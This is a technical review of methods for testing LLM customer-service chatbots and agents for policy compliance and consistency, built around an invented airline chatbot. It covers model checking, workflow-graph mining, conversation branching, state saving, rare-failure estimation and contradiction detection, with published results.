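A program can apply such a rule to recorded or live conversations. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for checking information, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that turns each message into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules about past events. The logic is exact, but turning messages into statements requires interpretation, such as deciding whether "I'd hate to lose that seat" is a withdrawal.

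### What a proof about the graph establishes

A program can also check the rule against the graph itself, a method called model checking. In the airline graph, only one arrow, labelled "says yes", leads to "Cancelled". After a withdrawal, the customer is back at "Booking open" and can reach "Cancelled" only by asking again, hearing the refund and saying yes. The rule therefore holds on every path through the graph, however long, which no number of test conversations could establish.

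The chatbot with fault B still cancels after a withdrawal, even though the proof is correct, because it doesn't follow the graph used in the proof. The proof would apply to the chatbot only if the graph described what the chatbot actually does, and a graph drawn from a policy document describes what it should do.

Checking a design is still worthwhile, because it is quick and designs contain mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on specifying and verifying such systems. One tool it covers, AgentProof, extracts graphs from programs written with four common agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows AgentProof checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 states took less than a second. However, the method needs a finite graph in advance, and many agents decide their next step only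 during the conversation.

The rule can be wrong too. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A checker will report no violation of a rule that doesn't express what the airline meant, which could be worse than having no check, so it is safer to have a person read each rule back in plain words.

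*RV4Chatbot* (2024) instead treats the chatbot as a black box, ignoring its design, and checks the messages it exchanges against a formal specification. This can reveal only what happens in the conversations that take place, so the tester still needs a way to produce the conversations that need testing.

### Taking the graph from the design

Some chatbots have a design that a program can read. On Dialogflow, Google's platform for building chatbots, a developer defines intents (things the user may want, such as booking an appointment), entities (the kinds of values the user may give, such as a date) and flows that connect them. In *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025) use a tool called CTG to generate tests from this design.

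CTG starts from one simple conversation per intent, generated by an existing tool, Botium. CTG sends the first message to the live chatbot and reads the reply. If the chatbot asks for a value, such as which service the customer wants, CTG looks up the values the design allows and starts a separate test for each. It continues until there is nothing left to send, then stores the replies as the expected ones and removes anything the test created, such as a calendar entry.

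The researchers used seven open-source chatbots to compare CTG with Botium and with Charm, which rewords Botium's tests. A test counts as correct if it reliably passes when the chatbot is working properly.

| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |
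| Seeded faults detected | 46 of 97 | 44 of 97 | 55 of 97 |

CTG does better partly because its tests bring the chatbot to the right state first. For a currency converter, Botium generated a test that opened with "now into Euros", and the chatbot replied with an error. CTG's test first asked to convert 30 dollars, so the same words then made sense. The 95% overstates how well CTG works across chatbots, because two of them supplied 429 of the 546 tests. For two others, only 57% and 60% of CTG's tests were correct.

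Most of the gaps in coverage arise because all three tools take their messages from developers' examples of successful requests, which rarely trigger the replies a chatbot gives when it doesn't understand. The tools also compare replies word for word, so a test can fail because the chatbot opened with "Good day" instead of "Hi". Because CTG stores a chatbot's replies as the expected answers, a chatbot that was already wrong when CTG recorded it will pass. Clerissi and Micucci (2026), in *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, say that such tools mostly test single exchanges, and plan to run five of them on 45 chatbots to measure how well the tools work.

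A chatbot built on a large language model may have no intents or flows to read. Its design may be mostly a written policy in the model's instructions, which nothing in the program forces the model to follow.

### Inferring the graph from conversations

The alternative is to talk to the chatbot and build the graph from how it responds. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called AgentEval. AgentEval can start a fresh session, send a message and read the reply, but it can't see the chatbot's instructions, tools or database.

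AgentEval begins with discovery, which in the experiments usually meant 12 sessions of up to six turns each. One session asks what the chatbot can do, two complete an ordinary task, and one repeats an earlier request to see whether the chatbot handles it the same way. In the remaining sessions, a language model reads the earlier conversations and picks something they haven't explored well.

Next, a language model reads all the sessions and gives each turn two labels, one for what the user did and one for what the chatbot did. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label because both are requests for the same information.

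A simple program then builds the graph by counting. Each chatbot label becomes a state. If one label directly follows another in any session, the program draws an arrow between them and records how often this happened and what the user did in between. Suppose two sessions with the invented airline went like this:

- Session 1: shows booking → asks for confirmation → reports cancellation
- Session 2: shows booking → answers question → asks for confirmation → reports booking kept

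The graph has five states and five arrows. The two arrows leaving "asks for confirmation" carry the labels "says yes" and "withdraws".

AgentEval then goes through the states a few at a time, and a language model writes tests for each. A test usually repeats the steps that led to its state, then has the user do one thing differently there, such as saying yes too early or leaving out a detail. In one test, the customer asks to see "my reservation" without having chosen one. The chatbot passes if it asks which reservation the customer means or offers to look it up, and fails if it shows one anyway. The researchers call these boundary tests, because each checks a point where the chatbot should stop or verify something before going on. AgentEval also writes functional tests, which repeat successful tasks from discovery.

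A simulated user runs each test in a fresh session, following the route but adapting its wording to the chatbot's replies. A separate judge reads the conversation and marks the test as pass, fail or inconclusive.

### What AgentEval found

Lin and colleagues tested the four agents in τ³-bench, which adds a banking agent to the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-Bench. They repeated everything five times. Another language model, the auditor, had access to each agent's source code and counted how many different boundaries each set of up to 50 boundary tests covered.

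To see whether the graph helped, the researchers also generated tests from the discovery conversations alone and from the conversations plus a written summary of the graph.

| Agent | Conversations only | With a graph summary | Going through the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 38.2 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

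AgentEval covered 38.8 to 46.0 boundaries per agent, 2.0 to 7.0 more than the generator covered with the summary and 0.6 to 9.6 more than it covered with the conversations alone. The summary by itself helped only for the airline. The benefit therefore seems to come from using the graph as a checklist, which stops the generator from repeating tests. The counts had standard deviations of 3.0 to 6.7 boundaries between repetitions, so the difference for telecom may well be due to chance.

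The tests also found real faults. The judge and the auditor, both language models, agreed that the agent had failed in 150 runs. The researchers compared each of these runs with the agent's policy and its actions, and confirmed a fault in 86 of them (43 of 69 functional runs and 43 of 81 boundary runs). They did not confirm a fault in the other 64, so a team using this method should expect to read the failures itself.

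Two of the confirmed faults resemble fault B. In one, a customer asked the airline agent to cancel an $8,872 business-class round trip, and the agent did so at once without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next turn. In the other, the retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking for confirmation. When the customer withdrew the request, the agent said it couldn't undo the cancellation. Both agents seem to have acted before the withdrawal rather than ignored it, but tests that included a withdrawal exposed the faults.

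Because the agents had few faults of their own, the researchers also planted some, in three ways:

- They edited one reply in a recorded conversation so that it stated a wrong value or skipped a required step. On average, the judge noticed 74.3 of 89 edits.
- They changed a rule in the agent's instructions. The tests detected 28 of 32 such faults.
- They made one of the agent's tools return or write wrong data. The tests detected 17 of 29.

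Tool faults were harder to detect partly because the agents coped with them. The retail agent often worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation, or noticed a problem and passed the customer to a person. The detection rates are also somewhat favourable to AgentEval because the researchers chose faults that would be visible in the conversation and relevant to an existing test. The rates therefore measure whether a test fails when there is a fault in its path, not how many faults AgentEval would find in an unfamiliar chatbot.

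### Replacing states with statements

A state such as "refuses cancellation" can cover several rules, for example one about fares and one about departure times. AgentEval's generator has to guess which rule to test and what the chatbot should do. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, found that 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests expected sensible behaviour that the agent's instructions, tools and documents didn't define.

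AdaT² uses rules extracted from the chatbot's replies in place of states. Each rule specifies what the chatbot should do under one condition. For example, all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. The chatbot often states these rules when it explains why it refused a request. AdaT² writes a basic test for each rule, then writes more tests by combining rules with a fixed list of 91 ways to change a test, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a proposal.

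With 126 statements there are 126 × 91 = 11,466 combinations, and a run could try only 400. AdaT² picks the statement least similar to those it has already used in this way. It then chooses the change with the highest score:

score = q(θ) × q(μ) × 0.5ᵐ

Here q(θ) is an optimistic estimate of how often the change can be applied, q(μ) is an optimistic estimate of the average reward from the resulting tests, and m is the number of times AdaT² has tried that change. The reward is 1 if the chatbot passes, 0.5 if the verdict is inconclusive and 0 if it fails. The researchers reward passes because they assume that real faults are rare and that a failure often comes from a badly written test. The drawback is that AdaT² becomes less likely to repeat a change that has just exposed a fault.

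Between 62.7% and 83.3% of AdaT²'s tests were valid and expected only behaviour that the agent's own material defined, compared with 47.7% to 68.1% of AgentEval's. AdaT² detected all eight faults that the researchers planted in the airline agent's policy and four of eight in the retail agent's, while AgentEval detected five and two. But AdaT² ran more than three times as many tests, which probably explains some of the difference. On the agents without planted faults, a person confirmed 12 failures from AdaT²'s 1,176 tests and 6 from AgentEval's 350, so AgentEval found slightly more per test. These failure counts are small and come from one set of tests per agent. AdaT² also produced a larger share of inconclusive results than AgentEval for every agent.

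Both methods usually tested only one side of a rule. If Saver tickets are refundable for 24 hours, the chatbot needs testing both before and after that limit, because one that refuses every refund would pass any test made after it. For each of the four agents, AdaT² and AgentEval covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries they reached. The test for fault C covered both sides by including a customer who really had become a gold member.

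### What an inferred graph leaves out

The graph leaves out any state that never came up during discovery, and covering the whole graph won't reveal the omission. Twelve sessions of six turns give the tester at most 72 replies, none of them from turn 9, where fault A first appears.

The graph can also contain routes that nobody has taken. In the two-session example above, the arrows allow a customer to ask a question and then confirm the cancellation, though neither customer did both. A real conversation could probably follow that route. But suppose the airline's chatbot also sold extra bags and asked customers to confirm those purchases. If both confirmation requests had the same label, the graph would contain the route "offers a bag → asks for confirmation → reports cancellation". A tester who treated the graph as correct behaviour would accept a chatbot that cancelled a ticket when the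 customer agreed to buy a bag.

Van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, shows how quickly such routes multiply. He simulated 10,000 cases of a process with seven activities, some of which could happen in any order. In the resulting graph, almost every activity had arrows to almost every other, including loops between steps that happened at most once per case. Removing the rarest arrows makes such a graph easier to read but can be misleading. Van der Aalst notes that unusual cases are likely to cause most of the problems, which is a reason for testers to keep the rare arrows.

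One state can also hide contradictory answers. In fault A, both conflicting replies answer a question about refunds, so they belong to the same state and the contradiction looks like an ordinary arrow from that state back to itself. Even full transition coverage of the cancellation graph requires only one question at "Booking open", so it can miss fault A, which appears only after a long run of questions.

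The tester can add the missing facts to the state, but the graph grows quickly. The cancellation graph has four states, and it would have up to 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 if it also distinguished two fares, gold and ordinary customers, and whether the chatbot has called the ticket refundable, non-refundable or neither. Adding only the facts named in a written requirement is more practical.

Finally, a mistake made during discovery can become the expected answer. AgentEval's functional tests record the values the chatbot stated, such as prices, and fail any later reply that gives a different one. If the chatbot wrongly said during discovery that a Standard ticket was non-refundable, the test would pass until the error was fixed and then fail. AdaT² has a similar weakness because it assumes the chatbot describes its rules correctly. A company with a written policy can catch such mistakes by checking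 the expected answers against it before running any tests.

### The test for fault B

The airline's tester doesn't need to infer anything, because the policy supplies the graph. The state to test is "Awaiting 'yes'", and the shortest route to it takes two messages:

1. Hello, I'm travelling on booking K7M2QX.
2. I'd like to cancel it, please.

As in the scripted test, before the customer continues, the program checks that the chatbot has stated the booking and refund and asked for a "yes", and that the booking still exists. If the chatbot asks something else first, such as the reason for cancelling, the simulated customer answers. A session that hasn't reached the state by turn 6 is void, unless the chatbot has already cancelled the booking, which counts as a failure.

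The tester then plays four endings, each in a fresh session with the database restored.

| Ending | The customer's next messages | What should happen to the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | "Actually, I'll travel after all." | It stays in place |
| Unrelated "yes" | "Actually, I'll travel after all." Then: "Yes, one more thing. Can my cat come in the cabin?" | It stays in place |
| Confirmation | "Yes." | The chatbot cancels it |
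| New request | "Actually, I'll travel after all." Then: "Sorry, I do have to cancel." Then: "Yes." | It stays in place until the last message, when the chatbot cancels it |

The confirmation ending catches a chatbot that never cancels anything, which would pass both endings above it. The unrelated "yes" catches a chatbot that handles the withdrawal correctly but then treats any later "yes" as permission. In the new-request ending, the chatbot must state the booking and the refund again before the final "yes" counts. A fifth session follows the first message with "Yes, go ahead". The graph has no arrow for that message at that point, so the booking must stay in place.

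The program has to check the booking database after every turn. With fault B, the new-request ending also finishes with the expected cancelled booking, so a program that checked only at the end of the session would pass the chatbot. The conversation is also worth reading, because the chatbot could tell a customer that their ticket is cancelled when it isn't, which would be a different fault.

All four endings in the table follow the same two opening messages. But the tester has to repeat those messages in every session, and the chatbot may word its request for a "yes" differently each time.

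## Saving a conversation and branching from it

If the tester saves the session just after the chatbot asks for a "yes", all four endings can start from the same wording of the request. Each continuation from a saved point is a branch. Branching can also show what a single message changed.

### Why two finished conversations don't show a cause

Suppose the customer withdraws the cancellation request in two full conversations, and the chatbot keeps the booking in one but cancels it in the other. In the second conversation the customer worded the withdrawal less clearly, but the chatbot had also left out the refund amount and asked an extra question about dates. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the cancellation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who labels a finished transcript can't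 tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

Two conversations given the same task soon differ. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) compared repeated runs of the same customer-service task and measured how much text they shared before they first differed. Full runs shared about 0.5% of their tokens, while branches from saved points shared 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

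*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) defines a branch as

S_B = S_C ⊕ Δ_B

where S_C is the list of saved messages, Δ_B is the list of new ones, and ⊕ joins the two lists. If two branches share S_C and differ only in the first new message, then either that message or chance caused any later difference.

To measure chance, the tester needs a neutral branch, which repeats the original message or sends something harmless. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this control when they test whether changing one action can rescue an agent's failed run. They restore the run, continue it five times with the new action and five times with the original one, and calculate

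effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The tester also has to decide what the customer does after the changed message. In the Turn Surgery experiments, Li and colleagues resent the recorded user messages, so their results don't include how a user might have acted differently. A simulated user that responds to the new replies is more realistic, but it may cause part of the difference between the two conversations.

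### What to save

The definition above covers only messages, which isn't enough for a chatbot that can look up and cancel bookings. The table lists what the airline's tester should save and what could go wrong without it.

| What to save | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | The chatbot has lost the booking number and its own earlier answers |
| The chatbot's memory, such as notes and summaries | The chatbot no longer knows that it is waiting for a "yes" |
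| Tools and databases | A ticket that one branch cancelled is missing from the next |
| The simulated user's state | The customer repeats a fact or forgets having withdrawn the request |
| Random seed | A tool that fails at random fails in one branch but not in another |
| Date and time | A Saver ticket stops being refundable between two branches |

Nakash and colleagues save the first five of these before every user message. For the airline, the tester also needs to save the date and time because of the 24-hour rule. *Planarian* (2026), a system for AI agents, saves both local and remote state and keeps each attempt's environment separate. If the airline's bookings are on another company's server, copying the chatbot's machine won't save them, so the tester needs a test version of the booking system that can be returned to an earlier state.

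### How a missing item can look like a fault

Suppose the tester runs the confirmation ending first, and the chatbot correctly cancels the ticket. The tester then restores the conversation but not the database, and runs the withdrawal ending. The ticket is already cancelled, so the program reports fault B even if the chatbot handles the withdrawal correctly.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) reports a similar effect with agents that repair software. The researchers saved a half-finished task whose progress was partly in a database outside the project's files. Agents that received only the changed files failed all five attempts, while agents that received the whole machine succeeded in four of five. In the remaining attempt, the agent had the database but overlooked a step, so only that failure was clearly the agent's fault.

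A saved state can also lack items that are harder to notice, such as the position in a sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. A fixed program made the tool calls, so no language model could add variation. They restored exact copies with the same random seed, but the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The original run had already used part of its random number sequence, while the copies started the sequence again. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference.

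Five restored copies of each state agreed every time, and the final result of the task never changed, so checking either would not have revealed the problem. A better check is to restore a saved point, send the original next message, and compare what follows to the original run.

Two copies of a run can also have matching databases and still behave differently. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt one recorded run in two ways and got the same database contents both times. After a logout, one version still accepted an earlier login token and added a playlist, while the other refused because the earlier token happened to be identical to the one the logout had cancelled. The databases didn't show this difference because the software kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory.

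It may be impossible to reproduce a reply exactly when the model runs on someone else's server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls returned the same reply when repeated. Testers using an outside provider therefore have to run each branch several times, including the neutral one.

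### Three branches before the refund question

The airline's tester runs the nine-message script for fault A. At turn 2, the chatbot correctly says that the ticket is refundable. The tester saves the session after turn 7, when the chatbot has answered the question about the cat's papers. In each branch, the tester sends a different message at turn 8 and then asks the same question at turn 9: "What would I get back if I cancelled today?"

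| Branch | Message at turn 8 | Correct answer at turn 9 | Answer with fault A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Thanks, that's helpful. | Full refund | Nothing |
| Topic change | How early should we be at the airport? | Full refund | Nothing |
| Correction | Sorry, I gave you the wrong booking. It's R4T8WD. | Nothing | Nothing |

The chatbot must give the same answer in the neutral and topic-change branches as it did in turn 2, because neither message affects the fare. Its answer must change in the correction branch, because R4T8WD is the Saver ticket from last month.

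With fault A, the neutral and topic-change branches give the same answer, which contradicts turn 2. Without the neutral branch, a tester might have blamed the contradiction on the change of topic. The correction branch still gives the right answer.

To narrow down the cause, a fourth branch starts from the same saved point, but the customer asks about the refund immediately, at turn 8. The chatbot correctly promises a full refund. Its statement from turn 2 is still among the six turns that the model receives, but one more turn on any subject would push it out. The tester must restore the session through the airline's own program, because sending the saved history straight to the model would bypass the six-turn limit.

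Every branch also needs a fresh copy of the saved point. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) saved one long conversation at four points and asked the same 200 questions at each. They restored a new copy for every question so that no question or answer could influence another. The airline can use the same method to ask about the refund at both turn 4 and turn 9 without the first answer hiding the fault. Liu and colleagues found that performance didn't decline steadily as the conversation grew, which is a reason to test several saved points.

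All these branches inherit whatever happened before the saved point. If the chatbot said "usually refundable" at turn 2, every branch contains that hedge. Graviet and Shah found that agents often kept working around a mistake in the restored state instead of reconsidering it. The tester should therefore save several different conversations, including some in which the chatbot worded its early answers differently.

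### Letting a model choose the branch

Nakash and colleagues' method, DIVERT, uses language models to choose where to branch and what the customer should say instead. It works in five steps:

1. A simulated user and the tested agent hold several full conversations about each task, and the program saves a snapshot before every user message.
2. A language model reads one of the conversations and picks the user message whose replacement would probably change the agent's behaviour most.
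3. The model writes three alternatives to that message, with instructions to keep the customer's intent but challenge the agent in a new way.
4. The program compares the embeddings of the alternatives with that of the original message and picks the least similar one.
5. The program restores the snapshot from just before the original message, sends the alternative, and lets the conversation continue to its end. The finished branch can then serve as a starting point for more branches.

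In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the agent has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent follows the policy and passes the case on without cancelling. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels even though the booking record shows no insurance. Under the invented airline's rules, the agent should go by the booking record in this situation.

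### What DIVERT finds with the same number of conversations

The researchers compared four versions to see what each part of DIVERT contributes. For each task, the first version used 12 full conversations, and the others used eight full conversations and four branches. The agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that newer ones now outperform. The figures are averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks, with a mean of about 93 tasks per domain.

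| Version | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations only | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches from a chosen turning point | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a new message meant to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, using the least similar of three new messages | 16.2 | 81 |

DIVERT found 19% more failures per token than full conversations did, but it found failures in only three more tasks. More than half of the gain per token came from branching alone, without the challenging messages. A branch uses fewer tokens because the agent doesn't have to write the opening again. Branching alone found failures in fewer tasks than full conversations did, probably because it kept returning to histories that the full conversations had already produced. Adding the challenging messages more than made up for the missed tasks.

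Some of the paper's other comparisons show larger gains, but they also involve more conversations. These are the results for the 50 airline tasks:

| Full conversations per task | Branches per task | Total | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 44 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 43 |

Adding eight branches raises the number of failing tasks from 37 to 44, but it also gives each task five times as many chances to fail. With four conversations per task, branching doesn't change the number of failing tasks, and with six it adds two or three. The rates and token counts for four conversations per task imply about 117 failures in 200 full conversations and about 121 in the mixed set. Branches therefore seem to save tokens but not to be much more likely to fail than full conversations. Choosing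 the turning point and writing the three alternatives takes about 430 tokens per branch, while reusing the opening saves about 1,360.

### Whether the new messages keep the customer's goal

A branch is a poor test if the new message gives the customer a different goal. Nakash and colleagues checked for this at more than 700 branching points in the airline conversations. A language model read the task's purpose and one user message, then judged whether the message pursued that purpose. It found that 25.27% of DIVERT's messages did not, compared with 28.12% of the original simulator's. By this measure, DIVERT didn't make the simulated customer stray more often.

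Both rates are high but hard to interpret. The judging model didn't have the rest of the conversation, so it may have rejected sensible replies such as a bare booking number. The same model also played the customer.

A message can also keep the customer's goal but change the facts. The customer who supplies an insurance number still wants to cancel, so the message passes the check, but the agent's correct response depends on whether the insurance exists. In a consistency test, someone has to read each new message and decide whether it changes the correct answer. This review is especially important with DIVERT, which favors the message that differs most from the original.

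### Why branches don't show how often customers meet a fault

DIVERT looks for the most sensitive point in a conversation and sends an unusual message there. The share of branches that fail therefore depends on how well DIVERT finds ways to make the chatbot fail. Real customers may rarely send such unusual messages.

Suppose 2% of the airline's customers make a false claim about insurance. The chatbot fails with half of them and with 1% of everyone else, so it fails with about 2% of all customers. A tester runs 200 branches, half of them with a false claim. The chatbot fails in 50 of the branches with a false claim and in one of the others, a failure rate of 25.5%.

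The tester can correct this if they know how often customers send each kind of message. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the calculation for models that researchers have deliberately made more likely to fail. It multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = probability in real use ÷ probability in the test

In the airline example, a failure after a false claim has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and any other failure has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. The estimate is (50 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) ÷ 200 = 1.98%, which is about right. But the single failure without a false claim accounts for almost half of it. Without that failure, the estimate would have been 1%, and a second such failure would have raised it to almost 3%. The calculation also can't include a kind of failure that never occurred in the test.

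DIVERT doesn't provide these weights. Nobody knows how often a real customer would send the least similar of three messages generated by a model for one point in a conversation. Branches from the same saved point also share a history, so the tester can't count them as independent conversations.

Branching can help with estimation if the method keeps track of probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) branches from partly written replies to estimate how often a model gives a rare kind of reply to a fixed prompt. The airline would still not know how often customers write such a prompt. To estimate how often customers run into a fault, the tester needs conversations that represent real customers, such as a random sample from the airline's records.

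### Reusing the customer's questions

Saved conversations have other uses. Burdisso and colleagues branch dialogues at a known turn to produce labelled faults, which are useful for testing judges. In *MH-RAG-DIVE*, Brehme, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026) save the simulated user's questions to reuse when testing chatbots that search documents.

The program stores the questions in a tree. Every conversation about a topic starts with the same question. After the chatbot replies, the program finds the most similar stored reply and takes the question that followed it. A language model then checks whether that question fits the current conversation. If it doesn't, another model writes a new question, and the program adds it to the tree as a new branch.

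In five-turn conversations, the program reused every first question, 71.4% of second questions, 50% of third, 35% of fourth and 23.7% of fifth. This reduced the tokens needed to prepare and check the questions by about 28%. But scoring the chatbot's answers took another 480,000 tokens with or without reuse, so reuse reduced the total tokens for the evaluation by only about 5%.

In this method, the chatbot writes every reply again instead of resuming from a saved state, so the results can't isolate the effect of one message. The method is more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, since both receive many of the same questions. The check on each reused question is important because a customer would respond very differently to "your ticket is refundable" and "your ticket is non-refundable", even though the texts are similar.

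### Interrupted topics in one conversation

"Branch" can also mean a topic that a user leaves and later resumes. *ArborMem* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *BranchMemEval*, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots can follow such topics. The benchmark has 100 questions in 33 sessions of 42 to 52 turns, and each session switches between three or four topics. For example, a user might discuss revising Sam's paper, move on to Sam's conference trip, and then ask a vague question that refers to the paper.

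Of the 100 questions, 26 return to an interrupted topic, 20 ask the chatbot to distinguish two similar topics, and 16 ask for the latest value after an update. Another 24 ask about something the chatbot produced earlier, such as a list, and 14 require facts from two topics. Each question has a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as another person's travel budget. A program searches the reply for both, which shows whether the chatbot confused two topics or failed to find the answer. After each question, the session continues with a stored correct reply in place of the chatbot's own, so a mistake doesn't affect later questions.

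Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, answered 66% of the questions correctly when it received the conversation directly. With ArborMem, a memory system that Lv and colleagues designed to follow separate topics, it answered 81% correctly, compared with 76% with the best of the other systems. Most sessions were short enough for the model to receive in full, so missing text probably explains few of the errors.

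All the topics in a *BranchMemEval* session share one history, and the chatbot is supposed to remember all of them. If an airline customer discusses a trip to Lisbon and another to Madrid, the chatbot should keep the two bookings apart. But if the customer mentions while discussing Lisbon that they have become a gold member, the chatbot should also take that into account for Madrid.

What happens in one branch must not affect the others. If a customer becomes a gold member in one branch, they must remain an ordinary customer in the rest. If the chatbot offers the gold member's extra bag in every branch, it may be reading a shared account database or a long-term memory that the tester forgot to restore. To check for this, the tester can have the customer say in one branch that the cat's name is Bismarck, then ask for the cat's name in another. The chatbot should reply that the customer hasn't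 mentioned it.

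## Deciding whether two answers conflict

Every test so far requires deciding whether the chatbot's answers conflict. A person can usually decide by reading two replies, but with thousands of conversations, a program has to do most of the reading. Strict methods compare numbers or database entries, while the most flexible methods give a language model the whole conversation. The strict methods are easier to trust but can check fewer consistency requirements.

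### Exact values and database records

The strictest check needs no interpretation. In the test for fault B, a program looks up booking K7M2QX after every turn. If the booking has disappeared and the customer hasn't confirmed the cancellation, the chatbot has failed.

Values inside a reply are harder to check. A program that searches for "240" will wrongly fail "You'd get the full fare back" and wrongly pass "You won't get your 240 euros back". A database check can also give the wrong verdict. It will pass a chatbot that tells a customer their ticket is cancelled but leaves the ticket in place.

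### Why "refundable" can look like "non-refundable"

MORTAR compares both histories and answers using similarity scores, which allow for different wording. But two texts that make opposite claims can score highly because they share a subject and most of their words. For example, "Your ticket is refundable" and "Your ticket is non-refundable" differ by one prefix. "You can get your money back until the plane leaves" agrees with the first sentence but shares few words with it, so it may well score lower against that sentence than the contradiction does.

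In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants produced a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences produced 0.98. No threshold can accept the harmless change and reject the negation, because the negation scores higher. This doesn't always happen. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models failed in 29% of cases where an edit reversed a sentence's meaning in this way.

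Shared words are much of the reason that embeddings can place a reversed answer close to the original. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared reversals made by small edits with faithful rewordings. Average word overlap with the original, on a 0-to-1 scale, was about 0.72 for the reversals and about 0.06 for the rewordings. The embeddings placed the reversal closer than the rewording to the original in all 180 comparisons. But in an experiment that controlled for overlap, reversing the meaning moved the embedding further than rewording did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore register reversals, but shared words can easily hide them. The method is least reliable when a chatbot reuses its earlier phrasing and adds "non-".

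### Comparing sentences in pairs

An entailment model takes two sentences and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. This suits the refund example better than a similarity score because its task is to compare what the sentences claim.

Two answers alone may not contain enough information to decide whether they conflict. "You'd get 240 euros back" and "You'd get nothing back" contradict each other if they concern the same ticket. In the correction branch of the last section, the second sentence concerns the customer's other booking, and both are true. Comparing the answers without the rest of the conversation can also miss a real conflict. If a chatbot says its brother lives in the city and later says he lives out of town, the two claims alone could describe different brothers, although the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

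Shil and Samui argue that entailment models also tend to miss contradictions when only a number changes in an otherwise identical sentence, when opposite claims are worded differently, or when the earlier statement is too far back in a long conversation. When they replaced the contradiction rules in SKG-Eval with an entailment model, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

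### VISTA's record of claims

The example of the two brothers comes from *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), a method that keeps a running record of what a chatbot has claimed. It processes each reply in four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words such as "it" refer to.
2. The model checks each claim against a reference document and the record, and labels it verified or unverifiable.
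3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (such as opinions), and abstentions, where the chatbot says it doesn't know.
4. The program adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the record and leaves out the rest.

If VISTA uses the airline's policy and the booking record as its reference, it should verify the chatbot's claim at turn 2 that "this ticket is refundable" and add it to its record of verified claims. The claim at turn 9 that "this ticket is non-refundable" then contradicts both the reference and the verified claims. If the chatbot is wrong at turn 2 and right at turn 9, VISTA should report the error at turn 2. But it wouldn't report that the customer heard two different answers, because the wrong claim was never added to the verified claims. VISTA could also miss the contradiction if the chatbot says the plane has power sockets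 and later denies it, but the reference doesn't cover sockets.

Lewis and colleagues tested contradiction detection on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported contradictions that are real with the share of real contradictions that are found. The last column shows how each model performed when the researchers simply asked it to judge the conversation.

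| Model | VISTA | VISTA with the full conversation | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

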